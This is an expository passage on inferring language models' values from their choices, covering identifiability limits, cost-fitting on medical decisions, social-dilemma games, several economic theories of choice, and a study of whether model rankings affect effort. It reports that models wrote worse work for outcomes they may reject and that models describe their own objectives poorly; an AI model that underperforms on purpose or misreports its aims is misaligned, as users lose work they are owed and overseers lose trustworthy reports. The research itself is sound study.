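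All three explanations predict the same choices, but they imply different ways to help the agent. The rational agent would be better off with more tokens, and the anti-rational one with fewer.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of the data, as scientists do, doesn't single out the true one, though it might seem to rule out the anti-rational agent. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both.

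No compatible pair of planner and reward function can be much simpler than the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. But a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become a complete pair. One such pair has a reward function that is zero everywhere and a planner that ignores it and follows the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward. These trivial pairs are therefore among the simplest. The anti-rational twin of any pair is also about as simple as the original, since it needs only two minus signs.

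These results require a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the true pair the shortest description. Simplicity would then favour that pair, but only because the designer had built the answer into the language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair for a human is much more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for wine and for chocolate. This is a conjecture, and it is less convincing for a language model in a narrow task, where "values tokens and computes averages correctly" is about as short as any description of the token policy. The argument from minus signs applies to both narrow and broad tasks.

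So people must reject the anti-rational agent for some reason other than its behaviour or complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann call such reasons normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions.

An observer of a language model can also use evidence that the theorem leaves out. Developers know roughly what they rewarded in training, and researchers can examine the internal activity of an open-weight model. Neither kind of evidence is part of the policy, so the theorem doesn't rule out that it could help.

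### Assuming how agents err

A researcher can make the problem manageable by assuming that the agent errs only in certain ways. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allowed for false beliefs, random noise and a particular kind of impatience. In their model, an agent multiplies the value of a reward after a delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which it values at $55 today. But it prefers $110 in 31 days, which it values at $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, which it values at $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

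Their program infers from a person's actions how probable each combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise is. In one example, a person goes out to eat three times. Twice she ends up at a donut shop, and once she takes a long detour around it to reach a vegetarian cafe. The program gives a 59% probability that she prefers the cafe, even though counting her choices would suggest she prefers donuts, because the detour makes sense if she wants to avoid temptation. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% also concluded that she prefers the cafe. The margin of error is 7 points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

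Other explanations remain possible. If there is a closed noodle shop on the detour, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed, as some participants suggested. The program spreads its probability over several explanations rather than picking one.

The anti-rational agent is missing from the list because Evans and colleagues don't allow a negative α, the number that multiplies every expected utility in their softmax choice rule. Making α negative and flipping the sign of every utility would give the same choice probabilities. Requiring α to be positive is a normative assumption, though a very mild one, and almost every method for recovering utilities makes it.

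### Asking the model what it believes

Researchers can also ask a language model for its beliefs. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses, where the relevant values are how bad different mistakes are.

Suppose a doctor thinks that missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm. If she must call each patient ill or healthy, she should say ill whenever the chance of illness is above 20%. If she thought it nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10%. Only her decisions about patients whose chance of illness is between 10% and 20% show which of the two ratios she uses. This helps explain why, as *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves, an observer can identify such trade-offs more easily when the decisions are more uncertain.

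It also shows why the observer needs to know her beliefs. If she calls a patient healthy while believing the chance of illness is 20%, she considers a missed illness at most four times as bad as a false alarm. If she actually believes the chance is 5%, she could consider it up to 19 times as bad.

Yamin and colleagues described patients to four models and asked, in separate conversations, for the probability of a condition and for a decision. A model could say that the patient has the condition, say that the patient does not, or decline to decide, which they call deferring. If p is the probability the model gave, the expected costs are

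- (1 − p) × c_FP for saying that the patient has the condition, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive
- p × c_FN for saying that the patient does not, where c_FN is the cost of a false negative
- c_defer for deferring

They assumed that the model chooses action a with probability

P(a) = exp(−cost of a) / Σ exp(−cost of each action)

and found the three costs that make its actual decisions most likely. This is the softmax form of the random utility model, with costs in place of utilities. Like utility gaps, the costs are measured in units of the model's noise, so only the ratios between them mean anything.

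They then asked each model what the costs should be. The table gives the share of decisions that minimise expected cost, given the probability the model stated. For the last column, the researchers included that probability in the decision prompt and fitted the costs again.

| Model | Costs the model reports | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
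| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that models describe their own objectives poorly. The costs that the models reported do explain their decisions badly, and the models generally exaggerated how much worse a false negative is than a false positive. But the comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers chose them to fit the same decisions that both sets of costs are meant to explain. The researchers also asked what the costs "should be" in a system for supporting doctors, and a model's answer to that can differ from the costs it uses itself.

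Deferrals are also hard to interpret. The prompt asked "Can you make a decision" about the patient, yes or no, and Yamin and colleagues treated a no as a choice to defer. But a model may have answered no only because the evidence was thin, without weighing the cost of deferring. In some conditions, models deferred on almost every patient. A deferral cost near zero then explains nearly all the decisions, so the fit looks excellent but reveals little about how the model compares the two kinds of error.

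The last column of the table is the most relevant to models that reason. Putting the model's own probability in the prompt made its decisions more consistent and raised the fitted cost of deferral relative to that of a false positive. Neither should have changed if the model was already using that number when deciding. The model may form a new estimate each time it decides, since its answers typically differed by about 0.1 when the probability question was repeated. Seeing the number may also lead the model to treat the decision as a calculation rather than a judgement about a patient.

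A second experiment supports this. The researchers gave the models accurate probabilities and predicted how much their decisions would improve if their costs stayed fixed. These predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers let the costs change too, so supplying the probabilities had also changed the models' apparent values. Telling the models which costs to use worked better, with a correlation of 0.56 between the actual improvements and those that full compliance would have produced. The correlation was 0.91 with costs fitted to the decisions made after the instruction. The 0.75 and 0.91 figures measure how well the cost model fits decisions already used to fit it, so they aren't forecasts.

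The method assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the probabilities, which barely changed the fitted ratios. A consistent error would be more serious. If a model gives a probability of 20% but acts as though it were 10%, its decisions about such patients imply a limit of four on the cost ratio when the correct limit is nine, and averaging more answers wouldn't reveal this. The stated probabilities changed when the prompt mentioned the costs, which is some sign of a systematic effect. For Llama, the typical change was 0.22, about twice the difference between repeated answers to the ordinary question.

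### Fitting values and errors together

In a game with several rounds, an agent's choices also depend on how far ahead it looks. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates values and reasoning errors together, using three games in which self-interest can conflict with the common good. In a public goods game, players contribute tokens to a shared benefit. In a collective-risk game, they contribute to avoid a possible loss. In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that they can exhaust. Each model played one to five rounds against a scripted partner whose rule was given in the prompt.

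The agent's utility depends on its own earnings X, its partner's earnings Y and an environmental outcome E:

U = { θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y| + θᵥE } / 10

Here θₘ is the weight on earnings, θₐ is the partner's share of that weight, θₑ is the dislike of inequality and θᵥ is the weight on the environment. The sizes of θₘ, θₑ and θᵥ add up to 1. An agent with θₐ = 0 cares only about its own earnings, and one with θₐ = 0.5 values a token for its partner as much as a token for itself.

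Five more parameters describe how the agent turns these values into actions.

| Parameter | What it allows |
| --- | --- |
| Precision, β | How reliably the agent picks the better action |
| Discounting, δ | Later rounds count for less when δ is below 1 |
| Short planning, ω | In this share of decisions, the agent looks only at the current round |
| Repetition, b | A pull towards its previous action, or away from it if b is negative |
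| Lapses, ε | In this share of decisions, the agent picks at random |

The probability of action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P_full(a) + ωP_one(a)] + ε/n

where n is the number of available actions. P_full comes from planning to the end of the game and P_one from looking one round ahead. Each is proportional to exp(βQ(a) + bR(a)), where Q(a) is the value of the action under that kind of planning, and R(a) is 1 if the agent took the same action last time and 0 otherwise.

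The last round of a repeated public goods game can help separate values from planning. Suppose each token contributed returns 0.6 to the contributor and 0.7 to the partner, and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. For a selfish agent, contributing a token costs 0.4 now and brings in 0.7 next round, so it contributes if δ is above 0.57. An agent with θₐ = 0.5 that cares only about earnings also contributes, for its partner's sake. In the last round, contributing brings no later return, so the selfish agent stops and the other continues. A selfish agent that plans only one round ahead never contributes. Researchers who saw only the early rounds could mistake a selfish agent's planning for generosity.

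Abels and colleagues ran 500 versions of each game on three open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They also gave the models 15 elicitation instruments, simple one-off choices adapted mostly from economics and psychology, such as dividing tokens with a passive recipient or giving some up for an environmental cause.

The one-off choices and the games gave different values. With no instructions about what to care about, all three models had a θₐ of about 0.5 in the one-off choices and close to 0 in every game. Their environmental weight was also high in the one-off choices and lower in the games. Abels and colleagues then used the parameters from the one-off choices to predict the last round of each game, where planning ahead makes no difference. In every game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

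Short planning can't explain the gap, but the gap could still reflect beliefs rather than values. According to the game prompt, the model's partner followed a fixed rule. A model might value other people's earnings equally in both settings but assume that its partner in the game is a program with no interests. The utility function has no parameter for this belief, so any effect of the belief would appear as lower altruism.

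To test the method on agents with known priorities, the researchers wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about the environment. For the 23 with a definite target, the correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the one-off choices. Intermediate priorities were harder to recover. Personas meant to put weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on earnings had average estimated weights of 0.47 and 0.48 in the games. The purely environmental persona had an estimated environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Restraint in the common-pool game can serve both the environment and a player's own earnings, so choices there may be weaker evidence of which one the player cares about.

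Fitting values and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models planned perfectly or that they had exactly the values in their instructions. In most cases, parameters fitted in one game also predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the intended values did.

That is good evidence that the parameters describe something stable about the models. It doesn't prove that the method separates values from errors correctly, and Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". The separation depends partly on their starting assumptions, which favour far-sighted, precise choice unless the data suggest otherwise. If selfishness and poor planning explain a low contribution equally well, the method tends to attribute it to selfishness.

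Both projects had to make assumptions about all three parts of a choice.

| | Yamin and colleagues | Abels and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values | Three costs, the same for every patient | Own and partner's earnings, inequality and the environment |
| Beliefs | The model acts on the probability it states | The model believes the rules in the prompt and predicts its partner correctly |
| Reasoning | It minimises expected cost, apart from random noise | It maximises utility, apart from five kinds of departure |

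### Whether a reasoning trace helps

A reasoning trace seems to provide information that choices leave out, since a model often writes down its probabilities, its method and its aim. Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows how such evidence can help. Alice has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and have concluded from his confidence that he is ahead. The two aims are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call.

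If Alice were a computer program, reading her code could settle the question. One version of the program would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of winning.

A trace raises the same doubt, because it may not reflect what determined the answer. A researcher can check this for beliefs and methods. Suppose a model writes in its trace that the chance of heart disease is 30% and that missing it would be four times as bad as a false alarm, then concludes that the patient has it. At that ratio, the diagnosis should change when the probability falls below 20%. On an open-weight model, the researcher can edit the 30% to 10%, remove the conclusion and let the model continue. If the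 model still diagnoses heart disease, the stated probability didn't determine the decision. If the diagnosis changes, the model uses a probability once it has written one down.

Traces are probably most useful for detecting reasoning errors. If a model multiplies by a probability twice, the mistake will often appear in its trace, and correcting that line should change the answer. In the choice between a sure 6 tokens and a 50% chance of 22, this would let us distinguish, without offering further gambles, the agent that miscalculates from the one that dislikes risk.

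Statements about values are harder to check. A trace that ends "so I should take the option with more tokens" fits an agent that wants tokens as well as it fits one that follows a rule about them. Editing the sentence can show that it affects the choice, but not that the model cares about the result.

Beliefs and costs taken from a reasoning trace, even an accurate one, may not apply when the same model answers without a trace. In the experiments by Yamin and colleagues, showing a model its own probability changed the costs that its decisions implied. A probability written in a trace might have the same effect.

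## Theories of choice that include the chooser's reasons

An agent without one settled ranking of the options may still choose by something stable, such as a fixed list of criteria. Economists and philosophers have developed several theories of how such agents choose, and most come with an exact test of whether a set of choices fits the theory, like GARP for purchases. The papers that introduced these theories are about people, not language models, but the tests need only a record of what an agent chose from each set of options, so a researcher could run them on a model.

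### Successive criteria

Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, describe an agent that applies two criteria in a fixed order. The first eliminates some options, and the second picks one of those left. For example, an investor may first reject portfolios that are too risky compared with the others on offer, then choose the remaining one with the highest expected return.

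A reasoning trace could follow the same steps. Suppose a model first rejects any gamble if another guarantees at least 5 tokens more, then picks the remaining gamble with the highest average payoff. It chooses among three gambles, all with even odds.

| Gamble | Guaranteed payoff | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: 0 or 30 tokens | 0 | 15 |
| B: 3 or 21 tokens | 3 | 12 |
| C: 6 or 12 tokens | 6 | 9 |

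The first criterion says only that C eliminates A. The second ranks A over B over C.

| On offer | Left after the first criterion | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A and B | A |
| B and C | B and C | B |
| A and C | C | C |
| A, B and C | B and C | B |

The model's pairwise choices form a cycle, and it makes each of them every time. No mixture of transitive rankings can produce this pattern, because the three choice rates add up to 3 and such a mixture allows at most 2. However, two fixed criteria account for all four choices.

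Cycles are common in experiments. Manzini and Mariotti cite one in which 64% of people made at least one cycle among three options. In another, grey jays all preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two raisins at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one raisin to the three. Au and Kawai (2011), in *Sequentially rationalizable choice with transitive rationales*, show that cycles can occur even when the first criterion is transitive and the second is an ordinary preference, as in the example above.

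The model violates Samuelson's condition, now called the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP), because it chooses A when offered only A and B, but chooses B when a third option is added. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices can be explained by two criteria applied in sequence exactly when those choices meet two other conditions.

- Expansion: if the agent chooses x from each of two sets, it also chooses x from the two sets combined.
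- Weak WARP: if the agent chooses x over y when they are the only options, and also chooses x from some larger set that includes y, it doesn't choose y from any set in between that includes x.

To illustrate the second condition, they imagine a diner who chooses steak over fish when those are the only dishes on the menu, and again when the menu also has many pizzas. Under this condition, she shouldn't choose fish over steak when the menu also has only a few of those pizzas.

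The choices don't fully determine the criteria. In the example, the model chooses A over B in the pair but doesn't choose A when C is added, so C must eliminate A at the first step, and A must beat B at the second. But B could beat C at either step. Manzini and Mariotti show how to build two criteria from any choices that pass the test. In this example, their method has B eliminate C at the first step, though the model didn't eliminate C at that step. So a researcher can learn that two criteria would explain a model's choices without learning which two it used.

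Some choices can't be explained by applying criteria one after another, however many criteria there are. Suppose an agent chooses one option over each of the others in pairs, but chooses something else when they are all available. The first criterion that separates the pairwise winner from any rival must favour the winner, so no criterion can eliminate it.

### Choosing what one can justify

The economist Thomas Schelling once went to buy an encyclopedia, found two on offer, and bought neither. He would have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Successive criteria can't account for this, because one of the encyclopedias must win its pairwise choices against both the other encyclopedia and buying nothing, and a chooser who applied successive criteria would then buy it.

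In *Rationalization*, Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni (2013) model an agent that has a ranking of the options and a set of rationales, which are stories about why some options are better than others. The agent can justify an option if at least one rationale puts it above everything else available, and it picks the option it likes best among those it can justify. This model can explain why Schelling, offered two encyclopedias, bought neither. He could have justified buying a lone encyclopedia, but he may have had no story about why one of the two was better than the other.

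If the agent can justify choosing an option from a large set, it can also justify choosing it from any subset that contains it, because there are fewer alternatives. Suppose the agent chooses y from a large set and x from a subset that includes y. It could have justified choosing y from the subset, so it must prefer x to y. If the agent's preferences must be complete and transitive, its choices fit the theory exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle. If its preferences need not be transitive, the test is whether its choices satisfy Weak WARP.

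In the example with three gambles, the agent chooses B when all three are on offer but A when only A and B are, so under the theory it prefers A to B. Its choices reveal no other preference. To learn more, a researcher needs evidence of what the agent could justify, and that evidence could support either ranking of A and C. If the agent could have justified A when only A and C were on offer, its choice of C shows that it prefers C to A. If it could have justified C when only B and C were on offer, its choice of B shows that it prefers B to C, and therefore A to C.

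Cherepanov and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Snyder and others. People choosing where to watch a film tended to sit next to someone in a wheelchair if the same film was showing in both places, but to sit alone if the films were different. Cherepanov and colleagues show that even a full cycle of such choices doesn't establish the natural explanation, that people wanted to avoid the person and needed an excuse, unless we also assume something about what they could justify to themselves.

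A language model's reasoning trace might provide that evidence. If the model argues for A over C in its trace and then picks C, it apparently could have justified A. This inference assumes that the model could have acted on the argument it wrote, which a researcher would have to test separately.

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) models how people justify their past choices, including mistakes, and so let sunk costs affect later choices. A language model could do the same only if it can see its earlier choices, for instance in one long conversation.

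### Choosing among what one notices

An agent may also fail to choose its favourite option because it didn't notice that option, like someone who reads only the first page of search results. If any pattern of inattention is possible, any choices are consistent with any preferences. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) therefore assumes that removing an unnoticed option doesn't change which other options the agent notices.

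If an agent chooses x from a set containing y, but chooses something else when y is removed, it must have noticed y, because removing an option it hadn't noticed would have made no difference. ItSchose x anyway, so it prefers x to y. The choices fit the theory exactly when the preferences inferred this way never form a cycle. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this condition WARP with Limited Attention.

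In the example, removing C from the three gambles changes the choice from B to A, so the agent prefers B to C. The theory again implies nothing else about the agent's preferences, and A could be its favourite or its least favourite. The agent may rank A over B over C and overlook A whenever C is present. Or it may rank B over C over A and overlook B when only A and B are on offer.

A language model is unlikely to overlook one of two short options, but it could easily overlook some of the 100 sets of answers that Seror listed in each question of his moral survey. Some of the GARP violations he found may therefore reflect inattention rather than inconsistent values.

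### Ranking properties instead of options

In Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), an agent's ranking of bundles of properties stays the same across contexts, while the context determines which properties count. The agent sees each option as the bundle of those properties that the option has, and picks the option whose bundle ranks highest. The theory builds on their *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), in which preferences depend on an agent's motivating reasons and on how the agent weighs combinations of them.

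In one example, a dinner guest called William chooses from a basket of fruit. He cares about size and about politeness, which means not taking the last fruit of its kind. He ranks a small fruit that he can take politely above a big one that he can't, so when the basket holds two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. When the basket also holds a chocolate-covered pear, its smell makes him forget about politeness, and he takes the banana. His ranking of combinations of size and politeness is the same in both cases.

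A model choosing between a sure 10 tokens and a 50% chance of 22 might consider only safety in one context and only the size of the prize in another. In the first context, it would take the sure amount, which has the property "guaranteed", because the gamble has nothing in its favour. In the second, it would take the gamble, which has the property "can pay over 20", because the sure amount has nothing in its favour. Neither choice shows how the model ranks the two properties. A choice in a context where both count would show that, and the ranking would help to predict choices between other options with the same properties.

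To test the theory, a researcher first lists the properties that might matter. Given that list, choices fit the theory if and only if they meet two conditions.

- If two options have the same listed properties in a context, the agent chooses both or neither (choosing both means that they tie).
- Call one bundle revealed at least as good as another if the agent has chosen the first when the second was available. If an available bundle is revealed at least as good as every other available bundle, the agent chooses it.

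The theory also requires that the same properties count in any two contexts with the same listed features, which keeps a researcher from inventing changes of mind to explain choices. This makes it awkward to apply to a model that gives different answers to the same question. Dietrich and List allow a context to include the agent's state, such as being drunk, so a researcher could treat a remark about safety in the reasoning trace as a feature of the context. But if every difference in the trace's wording counts as a new context, no two answers can conflict.

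Several explanations may fit the same choices, and Dietrich and List suggest that verbal reports could help decide between them. They suspect that people know which properties they care about in a context better than they know what in the context made them care. If language models are similar, a reasoning trace could be good evidence that the model considered safety, but poor evidence that the order of the options made it do so.

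The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz regards the theory as a rebranding of multi-attribute utility theory, which values options by their features, with some flexibility added. That flexibility matters for a reasoning model because different features may appear in its traces on different occasions.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, make no assumptions about how an agent chooses. They want economists to be able to judge what is better for someone whose choices conflict, and they propose relying on the choices that don't. They call x unambiguously chosen over y, written x P∗ y, if the agent never chooses y when x is also available, in any frame:

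x P∗ y if y ∉ C(X, d) for every set X that contains both x and y, and every frame d

C(X, d) is the set of options in X that the agent is willing to choose in frame d. Bernheim and Rangel call frames "ancillary conditions". To decide whether something belongs to the frame or to the option, they suggest imagining that someone else chooses for the agent. A car's colour would stay the same, so it belongs to the option, while the moment at which the agent decides would no longer apply, so it belongs to the frame. By this standard, whether a model thinks before answering is part of the frame.

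Suppose a model chooses between a sure 10 tokens and a 50% chance of a prize. With thinking off, it behaves as if it valued tokens by their square root, so it takes the gamble only if the prize is over 40 tokens. With thinking on, it compares average payoffs and takes the gamble if the prize is over 20.

| Prize | Thinking off | Thinking on | Unambiguous ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 | Sure 10 over the gamble |
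| 22 | Sure 10 | Gamble | None |
| 36 | Sure 10 | Gamble | None |
| 44 | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble over the sure 10 |

For prizes between 20 and 40, the two frames disagree and the pair stays unranked. Outside that range, both frames rank the pair the same way. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that if the agent maximises a utility function within each frame, and could face every set of options in every frame, then x P∗ y holds exactly when all the utility functions rank x above y. They also prove that P∗ approaches an ordinary preference relation as the conflicts between choices become small.

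P∗ never forms a cycle, as long as the data include the agent's choice from every finite set of options. It also never ranks another available option above one the agent chose, and every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

"Never" is a strict condition for a model that samples its answers, because one stray answer in a thousand would leave a pair unranked. A researcher could instead count an option as chosen only if the model picks it in more than 5% of runs. With fewer than 20 options, at least one always passes that threshold, so the proof that P∗ has no cycles still works.

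The four theories that apply directly to the earlier example, with A, B and C, lead to different conclusions.

| Theory | What the four choices reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Successive criteria | C eliminates A first, and A beats B second |
| Rationalisation | The agent prefers A to B |
| Limited attention | The agent prefers B to C |
| Unambiguous choice | B over C, and C over A, with A and B unranked |

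Masatlioglu and colleagues argue that choices alone can be misleading, even under a criterion as cautious as P∗. They imagine a shopper who ranks four products from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) and visits only the first aisle of a shop, which has room for two products. The shop always puts products 3 and 4 there when they are in stock, and the boxes for 2 and 4 are too big to fit there together. When 4 is in stock, the shopper never sees 2 and so never buys it. When only those two are available, the shopper buys 4. P∗ therefore ranks 4 above 2, although the shopper prefers 2.

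The theory of limited attention gets the order right. When everything is in stock, the shopper buys 3. When 4 sells out, 2 moves into the first aisle and she buys 2, so she must prefer 3 to 4. When 3 sells out too, 1 takes its place and she buys 1, so she must prefer 2 to 3.

Bernheim and Rangel can answer that the shopper's choices shouldn't count if we know that she saw only one aisle. This reason for discarding them comes from evidence other than the choices themselves.

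### Grounds for discarding a frame

Dropping a frame can turn an unranked pair into a ranked one. If a researcher ignores the answers given with thinking off, the model in the example prefers the gamble for every prize over 20. Bernheim and Rangel consider several grounds for dropping a frame and find problems with most of them.

Theorists are most confident in discounting a choice when the agent misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look only left before stepping into the road, but nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car. A model that answers without thinking may similarly mix up which option has the larger prize. A researcher can check by asking it to state the prizes and the odds, again without letting it think first.

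It's less clear how to treat a choice when the model states the options correctly but doesn't work out that a 50% chance of 22 tokens is worth 11 on average. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if the agent was wrong about the options, not if it just chose badly given what it understood. An agent needs to know the average if it wants to maximise it, but not if it wants to avoid ending up with nothing.

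We could perhaps also choose by coherence, keeping the frame in which the agent's choices are consistent and ignoring the other. This would often favour thinking, since models usually choose more consistently with it. But any behaviour is coherent if we look at a small enough part of it, such as a single choice. Both frames may also be coherent. Most of the models in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment had very few preference cycles even without written reasoning.

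P∗ can form a cycle if the data contain only choices between two options. In the example with three gambles, the pairwise choices alone give A over B, B over C and C over A. A researcher might prefer pairwise choices because they are the simplest questions, on the assumption that agents understand simple questions better.

How often an agent chooses an option across frames is a poor guide to its preferences, because there is no natural way to count frames. If an agent chooses differently with and without thinking, a researcher who tries ten prompts with thinking and one without will find a majority for the choice made with thinking, and can reverse it by writing more prompts without thinking. The agent may also understand its options best in an unusual frame.

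Finally, we could ask the agent which of its choices should count. A model might well reply that we should trust its considered answers, but it has to reply with thinking either on or off, so the reply is another choice made in a frame. If the model replies differently in the two frames, asking a further question raises the same problem.

A researcher can still use one frame to predict behaviour. If a product always runs with thinking on, answers with thinking on are the relevant data. This is a good reason to set the other answers aside when predicting what the product will do, but it doesn't make them errors.

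### The cost of a richer theory

A theory that fits more behaviour also rules out less. With three options, there are two possible choices from each of the three pairs and three from the full set, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice.

| Theory | Patterns that fit |
| --- | --- |
| A single ranking | 6 |
| Two successive criteria | 12 |
| Rationalisation | 24 |
| Limited attention | 24 |

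So if a model's choices among three options fit either of the last two theories, that is no evidence for the theory. With four options, the theories can fail. Suppose a model chooses x when offered only x and y, and also when two poor options, a and b, are added, but chooses y when only a is added. This violates Weak WARP, so neither successive criteria nor rationalisation can explain it. Limited attention can explain it if the model notices y only when exactly one of a and b is present.

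Most experiments on language models use only pairs of options, and pairwise choices can't test any of these three theories. They don't reveal a preference either, because they fit any ranking if we assume that the model noticed both options when its choice agreed with the ranking and only the chosen one when it didn't. To test the theories, researchers would have to offer sets of three or more options, and the number of such sets grows quickly with the number of options. The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form over 20 million triples.

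Under these theories, even perfectly consistent choices from sets of every size don't reveal a preference without a further assumption. An agent might choose A every time because A is the only option it can justify, or the only one it notices. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest considering only the explanations that restrict the agent no more than its choices require. Consistent choices then reveal the same ranking as in the standard theory. This convention is reasonable, but choices alone can't show that it holds for a particular model.

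Dietrich and List's theory can fit any choices if its list of properties includes "being option x in context K" for every option and context. They point out that the standard theory has the same weakness, because it depends on how the researcher defines the options. If "10 tokens with thinking on" and "10 tokens with thinking off" are different options, the model that switches to the gamble when it thinks has a consistent ranking. But then its choices in one frame can't be used to predict its choices in the other.

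## Whether recovered utilities predict behaviour in other tasks

A fitted utility function is most useful if it predicts what a model will do in tasks other than choosing between two options. The usual check on held-out pairs doesn't test this, because those pairs come from the same list of options and use the same question format as the pairs used for the fit. The utilities could predict held-out choices just because the model has a consistent habit, such as picking the larger number. That explanation is less likely if they also predict how the model advises a user or how well it writes.

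A researcher can test whether utilities predict behaviour in other tasks without knowing where a ranking came from. A constructed preference will predict behaviour in another task if that task leads the model to construct it in the same way. A raw preference will predict nothing if it never affects what the model does. Some utilities have already failed such a test. For example, those that Abels and colleagues estimated from one-off choices did not predict behaviour in repeated games.

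### Ranking and motivation

Forced choices measure how a model ranks outcomes, not whether it acts to bring about the ones it prefers. A judge at a dog show, for example, can rank every dog in the ring without wanting any of them to win. Mazeika and colleagues worried that models may have acquired goals nobody intended, which is mostly a worry about what models will act to bring about.

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested for motivation in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, separately for religions, animals, countries and political policies. Most options were to save a number of lives, such as those of 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of a given religion. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model on every topic.

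The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would, for instance, pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas if the model's essay on bike lanes won. For each comparison, a model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes. If the preferences in the ranking also influenced the model's writing, its text for the higher-ranked outcome should have won more often.

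The researchers ran three more comparisons to check that the models could write better or worse on these tasks and that the judges would detect the difference. The table leaves out ties, which made up over half of the comparisons between high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes.

| Text expected to differ | Compared with | How often it won | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
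| Appeal to make a maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The higher-ranked outcome didn't clearly improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. The appeal for effort clearly improved it in 25, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could.

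The 25 successes partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the experiment, Ackerman explains that a similar appeal had not raised scores on science, mathematics and coding tests. The researchers then looked for writing tasks where it did work. This is a reasonable way to find tasks that can detect extra effort, but the figure of 25 therefore doesn't show how often such appeals work in general.

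The prompts also told the models to focus solely on the topic and not to mention the sponsor, which a model could have taken as an instruction to ignore the reward. But the models evidently took some account of what the sponsor would fund, because they wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, such as research into bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, and those prompts used the same format.

Given the result for harmful outcomes, we also can't conclude from the main comparison that rankings never affect effort. The researchers chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because of where they fell in the fitted rankings. Still, any sensible ranking would put a bioweapon below almost everything else, so a utility function that included it would have predicted the worse writing. Ackerman also reports signs of worse writing for the policies that models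 ranked lowest. Models did not try harder for outcomes they ranked highly, but they may do worse work for outcomes they have learned to reject.

The models answered the forced choices with reasoning off and wrote most of their texts that way too. Zhou and Ackerman repeated only the essay task with reasoning on, and again found no benefit from the higher-ranked outcomes. Reasoning could have changed a model's ranking, so the reasoning model might not have preferred the higher-ranked outcome. This seems unlikely for most of the options, because a model would have to prefer saving fewer people or animals.

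### Advice, refusals and performance

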